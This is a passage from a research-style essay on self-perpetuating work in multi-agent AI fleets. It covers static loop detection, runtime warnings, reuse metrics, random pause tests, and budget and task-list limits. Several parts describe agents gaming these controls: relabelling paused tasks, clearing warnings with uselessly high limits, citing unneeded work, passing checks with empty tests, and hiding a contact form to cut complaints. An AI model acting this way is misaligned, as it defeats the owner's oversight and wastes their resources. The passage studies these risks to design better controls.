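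The share also depends on how much the agents have to read. The median turn started by an agent's message had a context of about 500,000 tokens. Suppose agents' messages started half the turns, and people started the other half with contexts of only 100,000 tokens. Agents' messages would then account for 83% of the tokens read.

A different rule for attributing token use can reverse the conclusion. rulestack's *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* describes a single prompt that ran for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived teammates used 2.34 billion of the tokens, or about two-thirds. Tracing token use to the original request would assign all 3.57 billion to that one prompt, so none would count as internal.

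SoluTerminal has some better evidence of waste. Its agents sent each other about 7,800 messages in eight days, and some just repeated things to one another, though the post gives no count. Merges fell from 33 a day to about 12, and the median time from first commit to merge rose from 1.1 to 13.6 hours, while the automatic checks still took 11 minutes. An internal review attributed the slowdown to agents waiting for other agents' permission and to a main branch that was frozen for about 37% of hours. A disk failure and a day of filming in the same week may also have contributed. Most of this is coordination overhead rather than a growing chain of tasks.

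A fleet could have a low share of agent-started turns and still generate most of its own work, because an agent can keep taking internal tasks from a list without any messages. If the owner rewarded agents for sending fewer messages, they could communicate through the task list instead, and the share would fall without saving any resources.

### Finding unlimited loops in the code

Program analysis can find some dangerous loops before the agents run. IAL-Scan, which Hou and colleagues built to find infinite agentic loops, analyzes a program's code without executing it.

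The main example comes from a project called bisheng, where a loop sends a conversation to a language model. If the model requests a web search, the code adds the request to the conversation and sends the longer version back. This continues until the model stops requesting tools. A command that looks like it ends this loop ends only an inner loop that goes through the tool requests.

IAL-Scan first translates the code into a list of facts, such as a loop, a model call, a growing message history and a possible exit. It then connects these facts in a graph and looks for paths that lead back to their starting point. In bisheng, it finds a path from a model call to a search request, then to a longer message history, and back to the model call. Finally, it checks whether a limit covers the whole path. Bisheng's loop has no timeout and no maximum number of searches, and its exit doesn't count as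 a limit because it depends on what the model writes. A limit on only part of the path doesn't count either, because capping one agent's turns, for example, doesn't stop an outer loop from starting that agent again.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects and got 340 candidates, which GPT-5.5 narrowed to 74. Two of the researchers read the code for each and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, or 0.7% of those examined. In all six false alarms, the code had a real limit that the tool couldn't trace, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

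The number of misses is less certain. The researchers found seven by checking extra alerts from two other detectors based on language models, but nobody read all 6,549 projects. The filtering step was also inconsistent, as two more runs kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures. "Confirmed" means that the code permits an unlimited loop, not that anyone observed one.

IAL-Scan deliberately excludes loops that merely make no progress, such as a task list that keeps refilling, which is its main gap for detecting self-perpetuating tasks. It also has limited support for custom schedulers, which many agent fleets use to hand out tasks.

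Agents that aimed only to clear the warnings could add limits too high to matter. IAL-Scan is designed to detect weak limits, but it can't determine from the code how many turns a job should take.

### Warnings during a run

Other checks run while the agents are working. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends stopping a loop if, for example, the last three outputs are identical or the same error keeps returning. This rule might have stopped the accounting agent that made more than 15,000 calls over one corrupted record. It would miss the Codex review cycle, because every review produced new findings.

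*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider set of warning signs. The system it studied had one agent to direct the work, one to search and one to run code. The system attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with at most eight steps per question. A program checked for repeated actions, searches that turned up little new information, missing evidence and strings of tool errors.

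The system produced a usable answer in 98 runs and failed in 67. Of the failed runs, 56 had triggered a warning, and on average 58.1% of their tokens came after the first one. Stopping every run at its first warning could therefore save many tokens, but the published counts imply that it would also have lost 27 of the 98 usable answers. Some of those 27 were probably wrong, since a model that graded 30 usable answers marked only 12 correct.

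Li and colleagues therefore treat a warning as a reason to intervene, not to stop. In a small trial with ten medium-difficulty questions, the system responded to warnings by varying its searches or requiring better evidence. It produced usable answers to eight out of ten questions, compared with 53 out of 86 for all medium-difficulty questions in the main run. The share of tokens that failed runs used after the first warning fell from 64% to 30%, but the 30% comes from a single run.

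*BAGEN* (2026) gives a better idea of the downside of stopping early. In its tests, the program ended a run as soon as the model predicted that the run couldn't succeed. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens, but it also most often abandoned runs that would have succeeded.

These methods detect work that is failing. Li and colleagues define waste as computing spent on runs without a usable, grounded answer, so an accurate page on shipping rules that nobody reads would not count as waste. Their information signal counts newly found web addresses and extracted facts, so an agent trying to avoid warnings could keep opening irrelevant pages.

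### Does anyone use the result?

A more direct test is to count how often anyone uses what the fleet produces. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behind EvoMap* for a network where agents publish reusable instructions for other agents. Their data covers about 1.6 million items and 128,000 agents over 47 days. Other agents never downloaded 98% of the items.

Agents on EvoMap earn credits when the network approves an item, and more if others reuse it. Ye and colleagues conclude that these rewards lead agents to mass-produce items. Approval depends on a quality score that relies heavily on what agents report about their own work. More than 84% of approved items passed with tests that checked nothing, such as a command that prints a line of text.

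The low reuse has other possible causes. Users complained that items were hard to find and that the central server was sometimes unavailable. Many items also dealt with very specific problems. Within groups of similar items, the ones agents downloaded were usually among the oldest. They may have been better known, but they also had more time to attract downloads, the same bias that affects estimates of R.

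A lack of reuse is a particularly poor sign of waste for tools that agents build during a job, because a tool can save more work than it took to build even if the agent uses it only once. In tests of *CUAWright* (2026), an interface for agents that operate computers, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol created 776 executable files and used only 24.7% of them more than once. In one task, it wrote a tool that combined a folder of images into a single picture so that it could find the medical records without opening each file.

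Research results can also go unused because people don't have time to read them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes groups of agents that were told to make useful progress in several scientific fields and not to stop. Within weeks, the agents had produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that the two researchers would need an estimated several months to review them all. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. Counting how many results were reused in those weeks would have measured how fast the researchers could read rather than how useful the results were.

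High reuse is just as hard to interpret if the users are other agents. *GitSwarm* (Shah, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) required every agent to state which earlier contributions its work built on. On a set of programming tasks, later agents reported building on 94.7% of contributions. Agents also had to list the version they started from, so a chain of useless edits, each made to the previous one, would score nearly as high, and a reported link doesn't prove that the earlier work made a difference.

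In this case there was outside evidence that the work was useful. GitSwarm scored 79.4% on the programming tasks, compared with 65.1% for a single agent that the researchers repeatedly told to continue. In a separate research project, one agent's failed experiment went unused for 49.5 hours before another agent developed it into part of the final design, so deleting unused work after a day would have removed it.

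For the shop, the most useful version of this measure starts with results that customers or staff have used and follows the parent links backwards. Tasks that aren't on any of those paths may be waste, if they have had enough time to lead to a result someone used.

How long code survives is a weaker substitute. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects and found that agent-written code was not modified sooner than human-written code. But code may also go unchanged because nobody runs it. The title of the follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code: How Measurement Choices Decide the Verdict* (2026), suggests that the result also depends on the method.

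Agents rewarded for reuse could cite or download each other's work without needing it. An outside measure such as payments is harder to fake, and Park and Choi found it the only reliable guide when success depended on visitors' behaviour. But payments may rise because of Christmas, which would make useless tasks look valuable, and a security fix may prevent a loss without raising payments. Agents can also influence a record they can't edit. If the owner judges the fleet by the number of complaints, the mail agent could reduce that number by making the contact form harder to find.

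### Pausing one kind of task at random

The owner can test whether a kind of internal task makes a difference by stopping it for some requests and comparing the results. Suppose the shop receives 300 customer requests a month. For a random half of them, the program skips every documentation task. The choice should apply to the whole chain of tasks that follows a request, because the tasks in a chain affect one another.

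The comparison also measures how tasks multiply, and because it doesn't rely on parent links, it works even if agents leave them out. If an ordinary request leads to 5 tasks on average, including 0.5 documentation tasks, and a request in the paused group leads to 3.8, the pause has removed 1.2 tasks per request. Documentation tasks account for 0.5 of these, and the other 0.7 must be tasks that would have followed from them.

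It takes longer to learn whether customers are worse off. If 10% of customers normally write again about the same problem, a month's data has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Reliably detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take around 680 requests in each group, or four and a half months of data. Rare harms would take far longer to detect, so pausing backups or security checks would be a poor and reckless way to test them.

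Nobody seems to have published a random pause test of a working fleet. The closest case is also from SoluTerminal, which built a workflow engine that passed work through many roles and stages. In October 2026 the engine completed none of its 69 tasks, while 195 code changes got through in direct agent sessions. The company deleted the engine, about 532,000 lines of code, half of them tests, and says things went back to normal for a while. This suggests the extra stages were unnecessary, but nobody assigned tasks to the two methods at random, so the engine may have received harder ones. It also broke down whenever one of its models ran out of quota.

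A random test can also give the wrong result. If other tasks are waiting for a documentation page, pausing it will block them and make the page look more valuable than it is, so the program should mark skipped tasks as closed. If agents working on paused requests read pages written for other requests, they still benefit from the documentation, and the pause looks harmless. Pausing documentation for one part of the shop's code and not another would reduce this second problem, though the two parts may differ in other ways.

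Agents could get around the pause by renaming the paused task. A documentation task might return as a "test description", and the two groups would look alike because both still got the work. The owner can guard against this by hiding the group assignment from the agents and comparing the total cost per request in each group. If spending in the paused group doesn't fall, the work has probably continued under another name.

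## Limits on task creation and what each one guarantees

An owner who has found a wasteful kind of task can tell the agents to stop creating it. General limits work even when nobody knows which tasks are wasteful. Some only end a run or stop the spending, while others lower R, the average number of new tasks each task creates.

### Turn, time and depth limits

A turn limit caps the number of steps an agent can take in one run, and a time limit caps how long the run can last. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) compared eight popular programs for building agents and found that all of them offer both. A program outside the model counts the steps and the time, so both limits hold even if the agent ignores its instructions.

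Ye and Tan also measured the effect of such limits, using one agent to write solutions to 70 programming problems and another to review them. With at most three rounds of revision and a budget of 50,000 tokens, the agents solved 37 problems and used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem. With up to six rounds and no token limit, they solved 42 and used an average of 34,606. The difference in problems solved could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The limited agents also received messages about their remaining budget, so it isn't clear how much of the reduction in token use came from the limits themselves.

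A limit on one run doesn't limit the number of runs. Codex's automations start a new run on a schedule, and OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* advises users to review the first few outputs and adjust the frequency if necessary. An hourly job limited to 30 steps per run still runs 720 times a month. A strict step limit can raise R if an agent that runs out of steps files a new task for the rest of its work.

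A depth limit caps how many levels of agents can start further agents. It leaves the width free. If every agent can start w others and the limit is d levels, the first agent can have

w + w² + … + w^d

descendants. With ten children each and a depth of three, that is 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110.

OpenAI's Codex has settings for the nesting depth, the number of agent threads open at once and the maximum running time of a job. An example in an earlier version of the manual allows six threads and a depth of one. The main session counts as level zero, so it can start subagents but they can't start their own. The cap of six applies only to open threads, so each one that closes makes room for another. If the main session in the interface check started all 826 child tasks itself, these settings would have made the tasks wait for an open slot but would not have prevented them.

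A depth limit on agents also has little effect on a shared task list. When one agent files a task and a new agent later picks it up, the new agent may start at depth zero. The shop's owner could instead use the parent links to limit how many steps a task can be from the customer's request. A limit of three steps would allow tasks 1 to 4 but rule out task 5, the check of the gift-wrapping fee, which is the internal task most likely to help customers.

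### Naming the work an agent keeps

*LCM* tries to prevent endless delegation without setting a fixed depth limit. When a subagent wants to start another subagent, it must name the part of the job it is handing over and the part it will do itself. If it can't name anything it is keeping, the program refuses the request and tells it to do the work directly.

A chain of delegation must end if each subagent hands over only part of its work. Suppose a subagent has 1,000 files to check. It keeps 400 and hands over 600, and the next keeps 300 of those and hands over 300. Each share is smaller than the last, so eventually a subagent has a single file, which it can't divide.

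This works for files because they come in whole units and their number doesn't grow. "Improve the documentation" has no smallest unit, so agents could divide it indefinitely. An agent could also meet the requirement by keeping something trivial, such as passing on the result, while handing over nearly all of the work.

The rule has three exceptions. The first agent is exempt because no agent is above it in the chain, and agents that only read files are exempt because they can't start others. The third exception applies when an agent divides a job among several agents working in parallel. *LCM* justifies this by arguing that siblings don't form a nested chain, but a sibling can divide its own share again. One of the system's tools starts an agent for every item in a list, and each of those agents can use the same tool. According to *LCM*, this has never led to infinite recursion, probably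 because each level works on a smaller unit, but the rule doesn't require the units to get smaller. The rule also doesn't limit the length of the list, so even a chain that is certain to end can involve thousands of agents.

The evaluation of the whole system found no runaway delegation, but it used only questions about long texts and did not compare the system with a version without the rule.

### Codex's shared token budget

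A shared budget sets one limit on the combined usage of a group of agents. Codex has such a feature, called a rollout budget. OpenAI describes it in a sample configuration as under development and off by default. rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)*, specifies that all agent threads in one rollout, meaning a session and the subagents it starts, draw on the same budget.

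A user who turns the feature on has to set a token limit, which is 100,000 in OpenAI's sample. By default, agents receive a reminder of the remaining budget each time another 10% of the limit is used. The user can also give different weights to the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. Both weights are 1 by default according to OpenAI, although *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, an independent guide, gives 0.1 as the default for reading. If an agent reads 40,000 tokens to write 1,000, it uses 41,000 of the budget with a reading weight of 1, but 5,000 with a reading weight of 0.1. A budget of 100,000 would run out on the third such response with a weight of 1 and after the twentieth with a weight of 0.1.

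Agents can exceed the limit because, according to the guide, each one can finish the response it is working on when the budget runs out, and stops after that. By the guide's estimate, ten agents writing 2,000 tokens each would overshoot by 20,000. If each agent also reads 40,000 tokens for that response and those tokens count in full, the overshoot could reach 420,000, more than four times the limit.

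Subagents have no token allocation of their own, so one that writes unnecessary tests can use up tokens that another needs to fix the shipping charge. The budget also covers only one session, so it can stop a runaway session, but a fleet that starts a new session for every task gets a new budget each time.

### Budgets that agents can't copy

Dividing a budget among agents is safe only if nobody copies it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and creates two successors. If each inherits the same permission, the pair can spend 200 without either breaking a rule. If a $10 budget were copied to all 1,110 descendants in the depth example, they and the first agent could spend $11,110 in total.

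Ye and Tan therefore require that the budgets an agent gives to its children add up to no more than its own. They suggest holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and returning whatever the children don't use to a common pool. In a test with three agents researching 50 topics, the allocations never exceeded the total, which mainly confirms that the program added correctly. One agent with an allotment of 40,000 tokens still used 56,000 before the program stopped it, because the token count for a model call is available only after the call ends.

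A program can also overspend when two agents check the balance before either has recorded its spending, and both conclude that there is enough. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) addresses this with a feature of the programming language Rust that lets a program use a value at most once. Code that copies a budget, spends it twice or uses it after handing it to another agent will not compile. In Khan's tests, a carelessly written ordinary counter overshot the limit in all 30 runs, while the Rust version and a counter that made agents take turns never did. A carefully written counter is thus just as effective, but the Rust version has the benefit that the compiler catches these mistakes, so programmers don't have to remember to avoid them.

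Khan's method still lets privileged parts of the program create new budgets, and it protects only a single running program. It must reserve money before each call without knowing the price. By default it sets aside four to six times the actual cost, so an agent near its limit may have to give up a call it could have afforded. A more accurate estimate is available but adds one to two seconds to each call.

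Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe an Amazon system whose budget, called fuel, is a number of model calls. A parent lends fuel to its children but can't lend more than it has left, and unused fuel returns to it when the child retires. They have a computer-checked proof that the agents below a root can't use more than the root's budget. The proof covers one batch of loans, and extending it to later loans and returns of fuel would take further argument. A call that reads 500,000 tokens uses the same amount of fuel as one that reads 5,000, and if nobody sets a fuel limit, the provider's bill is the only limit on the session.

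L3M also lets an agent set at most sixteen conditions that will wake it for a new turn, each with its own maximum number of wake-ups. The system never answers an automatic reply with another automatic reply, which prevents endless exchanges of automatic replies. Two models could still keep writing to each other, as Ash and Flux did.

None of these budgets requires the spending to be useful. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes one design that comes closer, EpochX, which sets aside a task's reward in advance and pays it out only when someone accepts the work. This would discourage failed work, but it wouldn't discourage agents from writing accurate pages that nobody reads.

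### A risk budget for irreversible actions

Wang proposes a budget for harm instead of money. Agents can start any number of other agents in a sandbox, an environment where outside controls prevent them from doing the specified harm. When an agent tries to do something irreversible, such as deploying code to the live shop, a supervising program charges the action to a risk budget shared by all the agents.

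Suppose the owner accepts a 1% chance that a job causes a serious failure, and each deployment has at most a 0.2% chance of causing one. The agents can then make five deployments before they use up the risk budget. The total risk stays within 1% because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the chances for each deployment. This holds even if the failures are related, for example because all the agents run on the same model.

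The weak point is the risk estimate for each action, which has to account for how the agents chose that action. In one of Wang's examples, half the candidate actions carry no risk and half carry a risk of 2r, so the average is r. If agents tend to request permission for the difficult cases, they may pick only the risky half, and counting each action as r would then underestimate the risk by half.

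Wang also calculates an offspring mean for authority alone. If an agent with permission to act creates ten candidates on average and 5% of them receive permission, the mean is 0.5, and each chain contains an average of two agents with authority, though it could contain many more working in the sandbox. If the mean for authority exceeds 1 and no budget stops the chain, making each action safer isn't enough to prevent harm. At a mean of 1.5 with Poisson offspring, about 58% of chains never end, and those chains will eventually cause harm, however small the risk of each action.

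This limits harm but not busywork. Writing tests, documentation and reviews in a sandbox uses none of the risk budget, so agents could do it indefinitely. Wang leaves computing costs to a separate budget. L3M has a similar gap because it reviews only actions that the system can neither undo nor confine in advance. An agent can edit files in its own folder without asking, so it could add a useless page of documentation there without review.

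Wang's guarantee is a theorem, and the numerical studies that accompany it use simulated branches, not real agents.

### Rules for the task list

Limits on the task list apply more directly to self-perpetuating work. The most detailed example comes from the business with 16 agents, whose queue had grown to 47 tasks within two days. According to Warhol, only eight of the agents can now delegate, and the queue holds at most five waiting tasks. Up to five more can run at once, each for at most 30 minutes. An agent that produces three low-value results in a row loses its next task. The owner's requests go first, even if the system has to send a running task back to the queue.

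This is one user's experience, as told by one of the agents. Warhol presents the changes as the solution but gives no figures from after they took effect, and with several rules involved, it would be hard to tell which one mattered. The newsletter also doesn't explain how the system scores the value of a result. In its example of a normal morning, a scheduled check-in leads one agent to ask another for a list of newsletters to partner with, so the rules still allow work that no person requested that day.

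Restricting who can create tasks lowers R if the agents that lose the right were creating a good share of those tasks. If only the shop's mail, coding and reviewing agents could add tasks, the chain would have ended with task 3. But the testing agent could get around the rule by asking the reviewing agent to file the task for it. More importantly, an agent that discovers a real fault needs some way to report it.

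A cap on open tasks limits how many can be open at once, but not how long a chain of tasks can continue. In the shop, each task has created exactly one other, so there has never been more than one internal task open at a time. A cap of five would never take effect, and the chain could continue forever. When R is above 1, the list fills up and can stay full, because each finished task makes room for a new one. The cap should count only internal tasks, or a list full of documentation jobs could keep out a customer's complaint.

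The effect of expiry dates, which remove tasks that nobody has started in time, also depends on the workload. A fleet with spare capacity starts its tasks quickly, so none expire. At R = 0.85, the shop's fleet closes 60 tasks a day and its backlog grows by one a day. If agents take the oldest task first, the wait reaches two weeks only when 840 tasks are open, which takes more than two years. Internal tasks expire sooner if agents do external ones first, but a security fix can then expire along with the busywork. Agents can also file an expired task again.

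Merging duplicates lowers R in proportion to the share of new tasks that are repeats. If one new task in ten duplicates an existing one, merging reduces R from 0.9 to 0.81 and the average number of tasks per request from 10 to about 5. It has no effect on chains in which every task is different. Merging too broadly would also lose useful work, since different tasks can have similar wording, such as "check the shipping fee" and "check the gift-wrapping fee".

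The strongest rule would require every internal task to trace back to an external request with money left in its budget. Tracing alone isn't enough, because all five of the shop's tasks trace back to the same complaint. Each request funds a limited amount of work, so if customers stop writing, the fleet stops when the remaining money runs out. The fleet can still waste money on every request, but it can't keep running without new ones. There seems to be no published test of this rule on a working fleet.

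The guarantee holds only if agents can't create requests or add funds. In the shop, the mail agent enters every complaint, so it could turn one email into three funded requests. A program that funds each email once would prevent this. Scheduled jobs need an end date and their own budget, or they will keep creating new requests indefinitely.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a related approach to security. The person who starts a session first declares its purpose and the files and kinds of action it may involve. A program outside the model then checks each action against that declaration. Limits on delegation depth and computing cost can only shrink as work passes from agent to agent. These controls are meant to stop attackers who plant instructions in text that agents read. They would catch a documentation agent that tried to access the payroll system, but probably not one that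 wrote a fourth page about shipping.

### Which limits lower R

The branching model gives a rough estimate of how much each limit would save the shop. The table compares a fleet whose chains would eventually end with one whose chains might not. It assumes that the number of new tasks each task creates follows a Poisson distribution, and that half of all new tasks come from the agents that lose the right to create them.

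| Limit | Average tasks per request, R = 0.9 | Average tasks per request, R = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | No finite average |
| Merging one new task in ten as a duplicate | 5.3 | 100 |
| Budget of ten tasks per request | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| No task more than three steps from the request | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Half of task creation blocked | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Merging duplicates and blocking task creation lower R. The budget and the three-step limit cut chains off without changing how many tasks agents tend to create, so the extra work comes back if the owner raises the limit. They are still effective because a small share of very long chains accounts for most of the work. At R = 0.9, a budget of ten tasks affects only about 17% of requests but reduces total work by more than 60%.

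A single monthly spending limit for the whole fleet is much cruder. At R = 0.9 and $2 per task, 300 requests cost about $6,000. With a limit of $3,000, the money runs out around the middle of the month, and the agents then stop all work, including answering customers. A separate budget for each request avoids this because a long chain can use up only its own budget.

These savings are calculated, and nobody seems to have measured R in a working fleet before and after introducing a limit. There is better evidence that limits control spending. Khan's budgets held in 382 sessions with real models, though they don't cover models that bill for hidden reasoning, and Ye and Tan's agents used far fewer tokens. Neither study checked whether the work the limits prevented was useful.

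### Blocked work, relabelled tasks and busy reviewers

Every limit that stops useless tasks also stops some useful ones. Muruaga's controls reduced the agents' success at their users' own tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. In the shop, both the three-step limit and the restriction on who can create tasks would have blocked the check of the gift-wrapping fee. Since agents already tend to stop too early on some jobs, tight limits may save money mainly by leaving more work unfinished.

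The owner can reduce this loss by letting agents record what they find without starting work on it. The documentation agent could note that the gift-wrapping fee uses the same code, and a person could decide whether to fund the check. Writing a note takes little compute and starts no turns. But someone has to read the notes, and an agent seeking approval for a task may describe it as part of the original request, which is hard to dispute when both involve the same code.

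Asking a person to approve every internal task doesn't scale well. With ten requests a day and R = 0.8, the shop's agents create 40 internal tasks a day. At five minutes per approval, the owner would spend more than three hours a day on them, and would probably start accepting tasks without reading them. If agents could instead complete ten tasks per request without asking, about 11% of requests would need more, or roughly one a day. For that request, the owner could look at what the first ten tasks had achieved before approving an eleventh.
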